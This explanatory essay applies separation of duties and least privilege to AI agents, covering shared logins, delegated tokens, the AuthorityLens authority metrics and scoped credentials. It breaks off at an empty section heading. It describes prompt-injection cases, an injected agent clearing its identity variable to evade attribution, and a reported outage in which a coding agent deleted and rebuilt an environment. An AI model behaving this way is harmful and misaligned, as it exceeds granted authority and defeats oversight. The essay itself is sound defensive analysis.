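# Separation of duties and write permissions for AI agents in shared systems

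## What separation of duties means and how it applies to an AI agent

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may authorise, carry out, record and check the same transaction. It is an internal control, meaning a procedure an organisation uses to guard against mistakes and dishonest staff. Accountants also call it segregation of duties, and its most familiar form is the cheque that needs two signatures. Auditors apply it to payments and payroll, and software firms apply it to changes to code and live databases.

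An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can change files, data or other systems. Companies now give agents access to shared systems, including code repositories, databases, the trackers where staff log work, and the tools that deploy new code. Several people and programs write to each of these systems and rely on what the others wrote. An agent that can write to all of them can take a job from request to completion without a second party, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

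### The four functions

Suppose a company owes a supplier $8,000. A manager approves the invoice (authorisation). A treasury clerk with access to the bank account sends the money (execution, which accountants often call custody because the clerk controls the asset). A bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger (recording). At the end of the month, someone who did none of these tasks compares the ledger with the bank statement and asks about any difference (reconciliation).

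The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, makes this division a standard for federal agencies. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025) calls for managers to separate the duties of authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them and handling the related assets, so that no one person controls every key aspect of a transaction. Elsewhere it shortens the list to authority, custody and accounting, but the exact grouping matters less than which functions one person holds at the same time.

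A clerk who receives customers' cheques and can also write off bad debts can pocket a cheque and cancel the debt. The customer won't complain, because the account shows nothing owing. A manager who approves invoices and also sends payments can invent a supplier and pay it. The ledger and the bank statement will agree because the money did go out, so only someone who asks what the supplier delivered will discover the fraud. Someone who sends payments and keeps the ledger can pay himself and record the payment as stationery. Someone who keeps the ledger and reconciles it can hide a colleague's theft by explaining away the difference each month, even though he has no direct way to take money himself.

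Combining duties can also hide honest mistakes. If a treasury clerk misreads an invoice, sends $80,000, and also keeps the ledger, he will record the same wrong amount there, and the ledger will match the bank statement. Having a second person check the payment helps little unless that person has a separate source of evidence. A colleague working from the original invoice would probably catch the error, but one working from the clerk's own note would not.

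According to GAO, separation of duties lowers the risk that managers override the controls but cannot remove it, because two employees may act together. It still deters wrongdoing because looking for an accomplice is risky. The person approached may refuse and report it. Some offices also have too few people to separate duties. There GAO expects management to design alternative controls, which auditors usually call compensating controls. These are later or weaker checks, such as an owner reading through the month's payments after they are made. GAO generally prefers controls that stop a bad transaction beforehand. Where managers cannot put one in place, it expects them to strengthen and speed up the controls that find errors afterwards.

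### How computing took the rule over

Computers that many people used at once raised the same problem in a new form. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for such machines, two of which bear directly on separation of duties. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. They valued this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

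Under separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) credits Roger Needham with applying the idea to computers in 1973. It gives the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. The keys can be held by different programs, as well as by different organisations or individuals, and from then on "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects.

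Least privilege limits the size of an agent's mistakes, while separation of duties involves a second party who can stop them. An agent whose only permission is to issue refunds satisfies least privilege, but it can still issue a wrong refund with nobody else involved.

Saltzer and Schroeder also defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. A principal may be a person, a program or a group. The computer can only separate principals, so a rule that requires separate people holds only to the extent that each person has one account and each account belongs to one person.

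Twelve years later David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the accountants' version of the rule into computer security. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) they argued that military models dealt mostly with who may read a secret, whereas a business mostly needs its figures to be right. Their model has a small vocabulary:

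- A constrained data item is a piece of data whose correctness matters, such as an account balance. Nobody edits it directly.
- A transformation procedure is a program that somebody has certified to take such data from one valid state to another. "Post a payment" is an example: it debits one account whenever it credits another.
- An access triple names a user, a procedure and the data items that this user may change with it. The system refuses any combination that is not on its list of triples.
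- An unconstrained data item is anything that arrives from outside, such as a typed form. A procedure must either turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever it contains.

Another program, the integrity verification procedure, confirms that the data are in a valid state, much as a reconciliation does. Every transformation procedure must also append enough information to a log for someone to reconstruct the operation.

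The model requires separation of duty in two ways. The list of triples must respect it, for example by not letting one user both enter and approve the same payment. Anyone who certifies a procedure, or decides who may run it, is also barred from running it. The second rule matters a good deal for agents, because a coding agent mostly writes and changes procedures.

The paper prompted a three-day workshop in October of the same year, whose proceedings are NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then the National Bureau of Standards). The model is hard to use in practice because all its guarantees depend on the certified programs being correct. Business software changes constantly, and in principle each change requires a new certification.

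Banks use a simpler maker-checker system, in which one employee creates a transaction and a different employee must confirm it before the software will complete it. A bank can enforce this through static separation, which is based on job roles and prevents anyone who may enter payments from also holding permission to approve them. An auditor can verify this by reading the list of permissions. Under dynamic separation, an employee may hold both permissions but cannot approve a payment that she entered herself. This suits a small team whose members cover for one another, but it requires a more complex system that records who did what to each transaction and recognises the same employee if she later tries to approve it.

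Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, showed that dynamic separation of duties fits formal models poorly. They described a policy of this type, taken from commercial practice, that a business could implement efficiently but that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria for secure computers could not express on their own. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty, but it failed both the Defense Department's criteria and Clark and Wilson's rules. A system can evidently separate duties well without matching the textbook model, which is encouraging for anyone applying the idea to AI agents.

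The version that most American security teams meet today comes from a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, whose fifth revision dates from 2020. Three of its controls matter here:

- AC-5, separation of duties. An organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then sets access permissions to match. Staff who administer access should not also administer the audit function.
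- AC-6, least privilege. It covers users and also "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits an agent well.
- AU-9, which concerns the protection of audit records. One of its enhancements moves the logs to a different system to protect their confidentiality and integrity.

NIST includes AC-5 and AC-6 in its baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, but not for low-impact ones. Two details in the catalogue fit agents well, though they were surely written with ordinary software in mind. In its discussion of AC-5, NIST warns that violations can span several systems and applications, so an organisation has to consider them together. An enhancement to AC-6 prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it, because that person would otherwise gain the extra privileges indirectly. A support clerk who isn't allowed to edit billing data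 could gain that ability in the same way, by asking an agent that is allowed to.

### A billing bug

Suppose a subscription company finds that a fault in its billing code has charged some customers twice. A manager assigns an agent a ticket to fix the bug. The agent finds the cause, edits the code, corrects 40 rows in the billing database, deploys the new version and closes the ticket. If the agent has write access to all four systems and none of them requires a second party's approval, the functions are divided as follows.

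| Step | Authorisation | Execution | Recording | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | Agent decides what the fix is and accepts it | Agent changes the repository | Agent writes the description of the change | Agent runs the tests, some of which it may have written |
| Correct 40 billing rows | Agent decides which charges are duplicates | Agent updates the rows | Agent's update is itself the new record of what customers owe | Agent repeats its own query to look for leftovers |
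| Deploy the fix | Agent decides that the code is ready | Agent starts the release | Agent writes the release note | Agent reads the error rate and judges the service healthy |
| Close the ticket | Agent decides that the job is finished | Agent changes the ticket's status | Agent writes the closing summary | Agent vouches for its own work |

When the manager assigned the ticket, she authorised the aim of the work, but she did not approve these 40 rows, this code change or a release on this particular afternoon. Those are the transactions that can go wrong.

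With the supplier's payment, the bank account and the ledger are separate, so the company can check one against the other. In the database step, the billing row is both what the agent changes and the company's record of the customer's account, so a single write both executes and records the change. A useful reconciliation then needs evidence from a source the agent did not write to, such as the payment processor's own list of charges.

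This can fail without any malice. Suppose the agent looks for duplicates by searching for two charges of the same amount, to the same customer, on the same day. The search returns 40 rows, three of which belong to customers who really did buy twice. The agent credits all 40, runs the search again, finds nothing and reports the correction as verified. The second search repeats the mistake of the first, just as the clerk's ledger entry repeated his misreading of the invoice.

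In Clark and Wilson's terms, the agent has rewritten a transformation procedure, certified it itself and put it into service. It has then edited constrained data directly, without using a transformation procedure. GAO, writing as an auditor, takes a similar position. It expects changes to information technology to be authorised, documented, tested and independently reviewed. The responsibilities it says managers might separate include designing, testing and implementing new systems, processing transactions, and managing databases.

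The repository's administrator sees a developer account with ordinary permissions, and the tracker's administrator sees an assignee who closes tickets. Each may miss the conflict, because it is visible only to someone who compares the permission lists from both systems. This is why NIST warns about violations that span systems.

### What an agent changes

The most obvious difference is speed. A clerk correcting 40 rows by hand might take an hour and notice along the way that one customer's two charges were for different things. The agent updates them all in a moment. GAO observes that the effectiveness of a control that detects errors afterwards depends on how promptly someone corrects them. A monthly reconciliation that was adequate for clerks may let an agent repeat an error thousands of times before anyone corrects it.

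Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as though its user had given them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In the billing case, a customer could add a line to her complaint saying that the fix also requires a $500 credit to her account. She wouldn't need a password, because the agent already has access. People fall for forged invoices too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a clerk knows that a customer's letter is not an order from his manager.

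Clark and Wilson distinguish between constrained and unconstrained data. The complaint is an unconstrained data item, so the model could be certified as a transformation procedure only if it were shown to handle every possible complaint correctly. Nobody can show that of a language model at present. The usual solution is to keep the model from changing the data, or at least to require another check between the complaint and the change.

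A company can also start a second instance of the same model in seconds to act as the reviewer. Two clerks who want to defraud their employer have to find each other and agree, and either may back out, whereas two instances of one model can make the same misreading or follow the same planted instruction without any agreement. An agent that works under a person's own account creates a further problem, because the system treats the person and the agent as a single principal.

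An agent also has no salary or reputation to lose in the way an employee does, and no court can punish it, so deterrence, one of the traditional reasons for control, has no obvious counterpart. GAO notes that controls which make detection and prosecution more likely can deter people from fraud. For example, an employee who knows that a colleague will reconcile the accounts may decide against stealing. Developers can train a model to avoid certain conduct, and an agent might behave differently when its context suggests that someone is watching. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment, because auditors' experience with human staff is a poor guide.

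Liability stays with the company and with the people who granted the access or assigned the work, and they can still be deterred. A manager who has to answer for what an agent did on her instructions has a reason to want a second check. But if the procedure requires only her approval, she also has a reason to approve quickly and move on.

Separation of duties protects against mistakes by agents as well as clerks, and the case for it is arguably stronger for agents because they work faster. Prompt injection is a form of deception, and under Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, deceiving one party should not be enough to cause a breach. Separation of duties also protects against concealment, which can happen even if the agent has no motive to hide anything. An agent that wrongly believes it has corrected 40 duplicates will say so in its summary, and if that summary is the only record,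 the mistake will be hidden. Worse, an agent pursuing its own aim, or an attacker's, could deliberately alter the record. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording a breach could replace preventing one because, while a thief who breaks into a flimsy cabinet with a good padlock leaves visible damage, a clever intruder in a computer can undo both the damage and the record of it.

The official texts do not yet fully address AI agents. GAO writes of dividing duties "among different people" and covers AI in a footnote, which says that management should control the risks in the data sources and in the processing that follows when an organisation relies on AI to inform, influence or execute decisions or actions. This leaves open whether an agent can hold one of the four functions, and whose function it is exercising when it does. NIST's discussion of AC-5 is slightly more flexible because it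 refers to "individuals or roles", and an organisation could assign a role to an agent.

Limited staff is also a weaker excuse for not separating duties when agents do the work. A small firm that cannot afford a second bookkeeper can create a second agent account, with different permissions, at almost no cost. It is much less clear that the second agent would catch the three customers who really did buy twice.

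## Deciding who counts as a separate party

A computer can distinguish only between principals, which in practice means accounts, so any two accounts will satisfy a rule meant to involve two people. This works fairly well for human staff because companies forbid employees to share logins. But with agents, a person and several programs may share one account, and one person may run a dozen accounts.

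Suppose the subscription company with the billing bug now requires a second account to approve every change to its billing code. Whether this stops a bad fix depends on who controls the second account. If the agent controls it, or if the engineer who gives the agent its instructions does, the two accounts count as one party.

### An agent on its owner's login

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the login of whoever started it. For example, a coding agent on an engineer's laptop can often use the credentials she keeps there. If the agent uses them to access a billing database, the database records both the agent and the engineer under her identity.

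The agent also gains every permission she has, whether or not the task needs it. Amazon Web Services advises developers on its security blog to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, because an agent chooses its tools as it runs instead of following a fixed path through the code.

Sharing access also makes the audit trail less clear. In its documentation, AWS ranks organisations by how maturely they manage agents' access. At the lowest level, agents log in with shared keys and use some of the same roles as people (a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on), so the audit trail doesn't clearly separate what agents did from what people did. One level up, each agent has its own role and its activity is logged separately.

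An agent's actions can be labelled even when it runs on its owner's laptop. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) divides the task into detecting that an agent caused an action, proving this to the service that issues login tokens, and recording the answer in CloudTrail, the log of activity in a customer's AWS account. Detection is fairly easy at present because coding agents identify themselves. Claude Code, Codex and Amp each set an environment variable (a named value that a program passes to any program it starts) containing the current session or thread number. The token can then include whether it is for a human or an agent, which agent, and which session.

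Steele is optimistic because agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. That is reasonable for everyday bookkeeping, but an agent acting on planted instructions could clear the variable before running a command. A check that relied on the variable alone would then attribute the command to the engineer. Even a correct label wouldn't stop the command, since the agent would still have her permissions.

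### The Cost Explorer outage

An AWS outage in December 2025 illustrates the shared-login problem, although accounts of it differ widely. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

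The newspaper's report said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three employees also spoke of an earlier outage involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, the spending tracker AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In an earlier reply, also reported by The Decoder, the company made the narrower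 claim that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

Amazon added that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting. It neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

The two accounts differ less about control than they seem to. Amazon is right that a script or a tired engineer could have done the same damage with the same role. But "the role was too broad" and "nobody else had to approve" both mean that one party could authorise and execute the change. Kiro's default prompt would not have added a second employee, because the person who answers it is the one who set Kiro to work. She might have caught a mistake by Kiro if she read the request carefully, but the prompt would not have given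 anyone else a chance to catch hers.

Amazon's remedy fits this reading because it brings in another person. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, meaning the live systems that customers use. That measure would make sense whether or not the software was to blame, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

### An agent with an account of its own

At its re:Invent conference in 2026, AWS announced products that would give agents their own identities. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes AWS IAM (identity and access management) for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. An agent would use this identity instead of, for example, a human employee's permissions, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*.

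An AWS feature now in preview can tell apart agents that run under the same role. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent. Administrators can then write access rules for a specific agent and find its actions in CloudTrail. This identity is more reliable than one read from an environment variable because the evidence doesn't come from the agent.

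*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that AWS compares features of a program's actual running environment with an identity template, then issues a short-lived credential that follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The credential is either a signed token, which lasts at most an hour, or a certificate, which lasts 12 hours unless an administrator shortens it. The preview natively supports Amazon's Kubernetes service, which runs customers' software on clusters of machines, and two parts of AgentCore, Amazon's platform for agents. An agent on an engineer's laptop would still need something like Steele's method.

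Separate identities let investigators see which agent acted, but they leave open who controls it. Consider an engineer who owns an agent with its own account:

- The agent proposes a change and the engineer approves it. This is a real check on the agent. If it has mistaken three genuine purchases for duplicates, she may notice. It is no check on her, because she can tell the agent what to propose and then approve it, much as a manager could invent a supplier and approve the invoice. GitHub has a special rule on whether the requester's approval counts in such a case.
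- The engineer proposes a change and the agent approves it. This is weaker still. She writes the agent's instructions, so she can tell it to approve. If it objects, she can reword the instructions and run it again. A junior colleague under the same pressure could refuse, or report her.
- The agent proposes a change and can also reach the engineer's login, perhaps because both are on the same laptop. It may then be able to approve its own proposal in her name, and the log will show two accounts acting exactly as the rule requires.

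An organisation has to decide whom it is guarding against before it can say whether an owner and her agent are separate parties. They may well be separate if it is guarding against the agent's mistakes, provided the agent can't use the owner's login, but they are one party if it is guarding against mistakes or fraud by the owner.

### The confused deputy

An agent with its own permissions often takes requests from many people, some of whom have fewer permissions than it does. The agent can then use its permissions to do something the requester had no right to do. Computer scientists call this weakness the confused deputy problem, after the title of a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program that acts for others using its own authority.

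The usual example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler has permission to write to the directory where it keeps usage statistics, and the company's billing file is in the same directory. A user asks the compiler to process her program and save some of the output under the billing file's name. She can't overwrite that file herself, but the compiler can, so the billing data are lost without anyone stealing a password. The computer checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but it should have checked whether the user could.

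The support clerk who gets an agent to edit billing data for him is exploiting the same confused deputy weakness. Prompt injection makes agents especially vulnerable to it, because even a customer with no permissions in the billing system can hide a demand for a credit in her complaint.

The weakness can also create the appearance of a second party. Suppose a clerk may enter refunds but not approve them, and an agent may approve refunds but not enter them. The company has separated the duties on paper. But if the clerk writes to the agent, "Please approve the Harris refund, I've checked it," and the agent complies, the log will show an entry by one principal and an approval by another, even though only the clerk made a decision.

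### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

The standard response is to include both the requester's identity and the agent's in each request. A token is a signed piece of data that a program presents in place of a password. If it names only the person, the system can't distinguish her from her agent, which is the same problem a shared login has. If it names only the agent, the system can't tell who made the request, so someone could use the agent to make changes they aren't allowed to make themselves. A delegated token names both. The person signs in, the agent proves its own identity, and an identity service trusted by both the company and the target system issues a token showing that the agent is acting for that person. The target system can then require that both the person and the agent have permission to make the change, and the log records both names.

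Such a token prevents the clerk's trick, because the system refuses the request if the clerk behind it may not approve refunds, even though the agent may. The token also lets the system enforce a more useful rule, which is to reject any approval where the same person is behind both the proposal and the approval, however many agents she used.

AWS opened a preview of a related product, IAM Credential Broker, on 29 November 2026. It obtains credentials for outside systems such as Salesforce and Snowflake. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that an agent acting for a user gets only that user's permissions, and that the broker gives the agent a short-lived token but keeps the underlying credential. The limit on permissions addresses the case of a clerk who wants more access than he has.

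It does less for separation of duties. The user consents once, and the broker then renews the token so that the agent can finish its work without asking again. Like the manager who assigned the billing ticket, the user authorises access in general, not to the 40 particular rows. A planted instruction can still do harm if the user whose agent reads it has the permission the attacker needs. The token identifies the user the agent is acting for, but not who originated the action.

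### Sub-agents and mutual approval

Many agents can start others. A main agent might send one sub-agent to search the code and another to write tests. Giving the sub-agents their own identities makes the logs more informative, but the main agent is in the same position as the engineer who owned an approving agent, because it writes each sub-agent's instructions and can start another if the first refuses. Text that has misled the main agent may also reach the sub-agents through their task descriptions.

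Agents that approve one another's requests are harder to classify. Suppose agents A and B can each propose and approve database changes, but neither can approve its own. If different teams run the two agents, and neither agent can instruct or restart the other, then A needs approval from a party it doesn't control. If one engineer runs both, or if A started B, the rule still requires a second account to act, but no separate party has to agree. Even with different owners, an agent that approves every request it receives adds little beyond a delay. Experiments are needed to determine whether two models would judge the same change independently.

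### Counting parties with AuthorityLens

A permission mode called "Plan" or "Ask" may allow more or less than its name suggests. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for working out how many parties a system actually requires.

The method starts with outcomes, meaning completed results that somebody would want to control, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder or reading a file of credentials. For a payment, the outcome is the arrival of the money, not the request or the approval. The researchers listed 599 outcomes across seven themes, including files, identity and access, software delivery, and data systems. They call such a list a portfolio.

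The next step is to identify the principals. For a coding agent, these may include the user, the main assistant, a model that reviews requests, and any sub-agents. Each must make contributions that an observer can attribute to it individually.

The analyst then looks for every group of principals that could bring about a given outcome, and discards any group that would still succeed without one of its members. The groups left over are minimal sufficient coalitions. The researchers' example is a bank that wants to compensate a client:

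- If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition exists and the bank can't pay.
- If the case handler can pay directly, the minimal coalition is the case handler alone. Adding the payment reviewer to the group changes nothing, because the handler doesn't need her.
- If the case handler can only request payments and the reviewer can only approve them, the minimal coalition is the two together.

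Agents start and stop while a system runs, so the analyst repeats this analysis for every state that the configuration permits and keeps all the coalitions found. If the assistant can delete a file alone in one state but needs the user in another, the deletion counts as a one-party outcome. This strict reading is sensible for a control that has to work every time.

Let N be the number of outcomes in the portfolio and R the number that at least one coalition can reach. For an outcome x, let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition that can reach it, and let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest such coalition that includes principal p.

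- **System Authority** is v = R ÷ N, the share of outcomes that the system can reach at all.
- **Authority Separation** is m̄ = (1 ÷ R) × Σ m(x), summed over the R reachable outcomes. It is the average number of parties that must act together.
- **Principal Authority** is a(p) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over all N outcomes. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can reach alone, ½ if it needs one partner, ⅓ if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition.

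Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called Ask, in which the user must approve some of the assistant's actions. Of the 599 outcomes, the assistant can reach 318 alone and 279 with the user's approval. Nobody can reach the other two. The measures work out as follows:

- v = 597 ÷ 599 = 0.997
- m̄ = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 876 ÷ 597 = 1.467
- a(assistant) = (318 × 1 + 279 × ½) ÷ 599 = 457.5 ÷ 599 = 0.764
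- a(user) = (279 × ½) ÷ 599 = 139.5 ÷ 599 = 0.233

The average divides by 597 because an unreachable outcome has no coalition to measure. Each principal's score divides by 599, so outcomes the principal can't contribute to lower it.

The parties' Principal Authority scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose A can reach an outcome alone, while B and C can reach it only together. Their scores are 1, ½ and ½, which add up to 2. The Shapley value, a standard measure of power from game theory, would give them ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. Chen and colleagues chose their own measure because B and C's joint power doesn't reduce A's ability to act alone. That seems right for a security audit. A company with five agents that can each delete the billing database has five parties to worry about, and scoring each at one-fifth would hide the fact that any of them can do it alone.

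### Results for 13 configurations

The researchers applied the method to three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, by inspecting source code and running experiments in simulated environments. "Model Review" in the table is an option in Gemini CLI that sends requests to a second model. A dash means the configuration has no score for that party.

| Configuration | Outcomes reachable (of 599) | Main assistant's score | User's score | Model reviewer's score |
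|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 0.764 | 0.233 | – |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 0.764 | – | 0.457 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | – | – |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0.896 | 0.000 | – |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0.896 | 0.000 | – |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 0.527 | 0.395 | – |
| Gemini Default + Model Review | 552 | 0.338 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 0.603 | 0.319 | – |
| Gemini Auto-edit + Model Review | 552 | 0.364 | 0.213 | 0.345 |
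| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 0.916 | 0.006 | – |
| Gemini Yolo + Model Review | 552 | 0.468 | 0.004 | 0.450 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 0.121 | 0.006 | – |
| Gemini Plan + Model Review | 76 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.052 |

Switching Codex from Ask to Full Access adds only two outcomes to those it can reach. The main change is that the assistant can reach all 599 outcomes alone, up from 318, which lowers the average number of required parties from 1.467 to exactly 1.

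OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still change files through the command line or delegate to sub-agents that have the command line too. As a result, it can reach all the same outcomes in Plan mode as in Build mode, and it doesn't need the user for any of them. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes drops from 552 to 76, or 12.7% of the portfolio. An administrator therefore can't assume that two modes with the same name give the same protection.

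Gemini's other modes reach the same 552 outcomes but differ in how many parties they require. The user must confirm 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and seven in Yolo. Turning on Model Review adds the reviewing model to nearly every coalition. The average number of required parties rises from 1.857 to 2.837 in Default and almost doubles in Yolo, from 1.013 to 1.993. Eleven outcomes still need only one party because they are complete before the review.

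A reviewer may also be able to act alone. In Codex's Auto mode, a model called the Guardian takes over the user's reviewing role and can reach 134 outcomes by itself. The assistant can reach the same outcomes without the Guardian, so the average stays at 1.467. An auditor who saw the Guardian listed as a reviewer might assume it could only approve or reject actions.

Adding an agent can divide authority, so that the first agent needs the second, or duplicate it, so that either can act alone. The results for sub-agents support the concern about delegation, because adding one mostly duplicates authority. A sub-agent that Codex starts inherits the main assistant's permissions and gets the same score, 0.764 in Ask and 1.000 in Full Access. OpenCode's Explore sub-agent, although meant for looking through code, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini has a narrower sub-agent, Investigator,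 which can only read and scores 0.115 without Model Review, and its CLI Help sub-agent scores zero. An organisation that adds agents with duplicate authority increases the number of parties able to make a change, but not the number required to agree to it.

### What the count leaves out

Chen and colleagues measure what a configuration makes possible. A high score doesn't mean the agent will use its authority or that the result would be harmful. The score weights every outcome equally, so two systems with equal scores could pose very different risks. The results apply only to the product versions the researchers examined.

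Errors in the analysis would mostly make the products look better than they are. If the researchers missed a way to reach an outcome, the system can do more than they found, or needs fewer parties to do it. The scores for individual principals could be too high or too low.

A more serious limit is that the method counts each reviewer as a full party, even if it is careless or its judgement closely follows the assistant's. Codex's Ask and Auto modes both score 1.467, although a person reviews in the first and a model in the second. A reviewer that approved everything would get the same score. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that people accept most permission prompts anyway.

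The analyst must also decide who the principals are before counting, and this decision greatly affects an assessment of separation of duties. In Ask mode, the user who approves the assistant's actions is usually the person who gave it the task. A company that wants protection against its own engineers should therefore count the user and the assistant as one party. All 597 reachable outcomes would then need only one party, so the average would fall from 1.467 to 1, the same as in Full Access.

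## Limiting what an agent's credentials can change

A company that counts an engineer and her agent as one party still has to decide how much that party can change alone. That depends on the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to prove that it may act. A credential's scope defines which resources it covers, which operations it allows, and how long and how many times it can be used. Narrowing the scope applies the principle of least privilege. The strictest option is to give the agent no write credential and have another program make its changes.

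### Five limits on a write credential

The agent that fixes the billing bug writes to a repository, a database, a ticket tracker and a deployment tool. The company can limit the agent's write access to each one by resource, operation, data field or row, duration, and the number or size of writes.

Limiting which resources a credential covers can greatly reduce what an agent can change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older "classic" token. If the token has the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can grant read-only access to that repository alone.

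Deployment tools can apply the same kind of limit to environments, which are separate copies of a system for testing and live use. On GitHub, a company can attach one deployment key to staging (the test copy) and another to production (the live copy). An automated job assigned to staging then never receives the production key.

Platforms also group permissions by how much access they give. GitHub's repository roles run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Ticket trackers differ in how finely they divide permissions. In Jira, an administrator can grant separate permissions to comment on tickets, edit them or change their status, so an agent can be allowed to report what it did but not to mark the ticket as done. GitHub's issue tracker is coarser, because a fine-grained token with write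 access to issues lets an agent comment on them, edit them and close them.

Databases offer the finest control. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can let an account update one column of a table and only read the rest. A row-level policy can also restrict the account to rows that meet a condition, such as charges from the fortnight when the bug was live. But a column grant restricts nothing if the account also has permission to update the whole table, and row policies don't normally apply to the table's owner. An agent that logs in with the billing application's own account may therefore bypass both limits.

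A credential's lifetime is easy to limit, since most token services can set an expiry time. Limits on the number or size of changes are much rarer. The MySQL database can cap how many updates an account makes in an hour, but it counts statements, and one statement can change every row in a table. A company that wants to cap rows or money usually has to write a stored procedure, a small program inside the database. The agent then calls this program, a modern form of Clark and Wilson's transformation procedure, instead of editing the table.

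The agent's permissions for the billing ticket might look like this. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes held for review before anyone merges them.

| System | Resource | Operations | Fields or rows | Lifetime | Number or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | The billing service's repository | Read, push a new branch, open a pull request | Any file except those that control releases | Two hours | One pull request |
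| Billing database | The production table of charges | Read, and issue credits through one procedure | The credit column, for charges made while the bug was live | 30 minutes | 60 credits, none larger than the original charge |
| Ticket tracker | This ticket | Read and comment | Comments, but not status | Until someone closes the ticket | Ten comments |
| Deployment tool | The staging environment | Start a release, read the error rate | Does not apply | Two hours | Three releases |

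No single product enforces every cell. A fine-grained GitHub token can be restricted to one repository and denied permission to change GitHub workflow files, but it can't be restricted to one branch, so the repository's rules have to protect the main branch. Jira grants permissions by project, so limiting the agent to one ticket requires another program between the agent and Jira.

These limits would stop the customer who hid a demand for a $500 credit in her complaint from getting it, provided her charge was less than $500. They would not stop the company from wrongly crediting the three customers who really did buy twice, because those charges are in the right table, from the right fortnight and for the right amounts.

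### Scoped tokens under attack

Prompt injection makes narrow scopes more valuable, because they still apply after the model has followed a planted instruction. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured whether a model was compromised separately from the consequences. He gave five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each model read text containing a planted instruction and chose its next action. He then submitted that same request under a broad token and under three kinds of scoped token, so that variation between model runs would not affect the comparison.

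The models chose an action outside their task 2,054 times. With the broad token, 1,649 of those actions went through (8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model), and with the scoped tokens none did.

Hagverdiyev counts a request as harmful only if it falls outside the scope, so a scoped token that works properly will always score zero. He also wrote the scopes himself, knowing the tasks. His findings on how scoping affects the models' work are more informative. The scoped tokens refused none of the requests that the tasks permitted, and after a refusal the models usually carried on safely, though the rate ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B. He did not check whether the models finished the tasks correctly.

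### The PocketOS deletion

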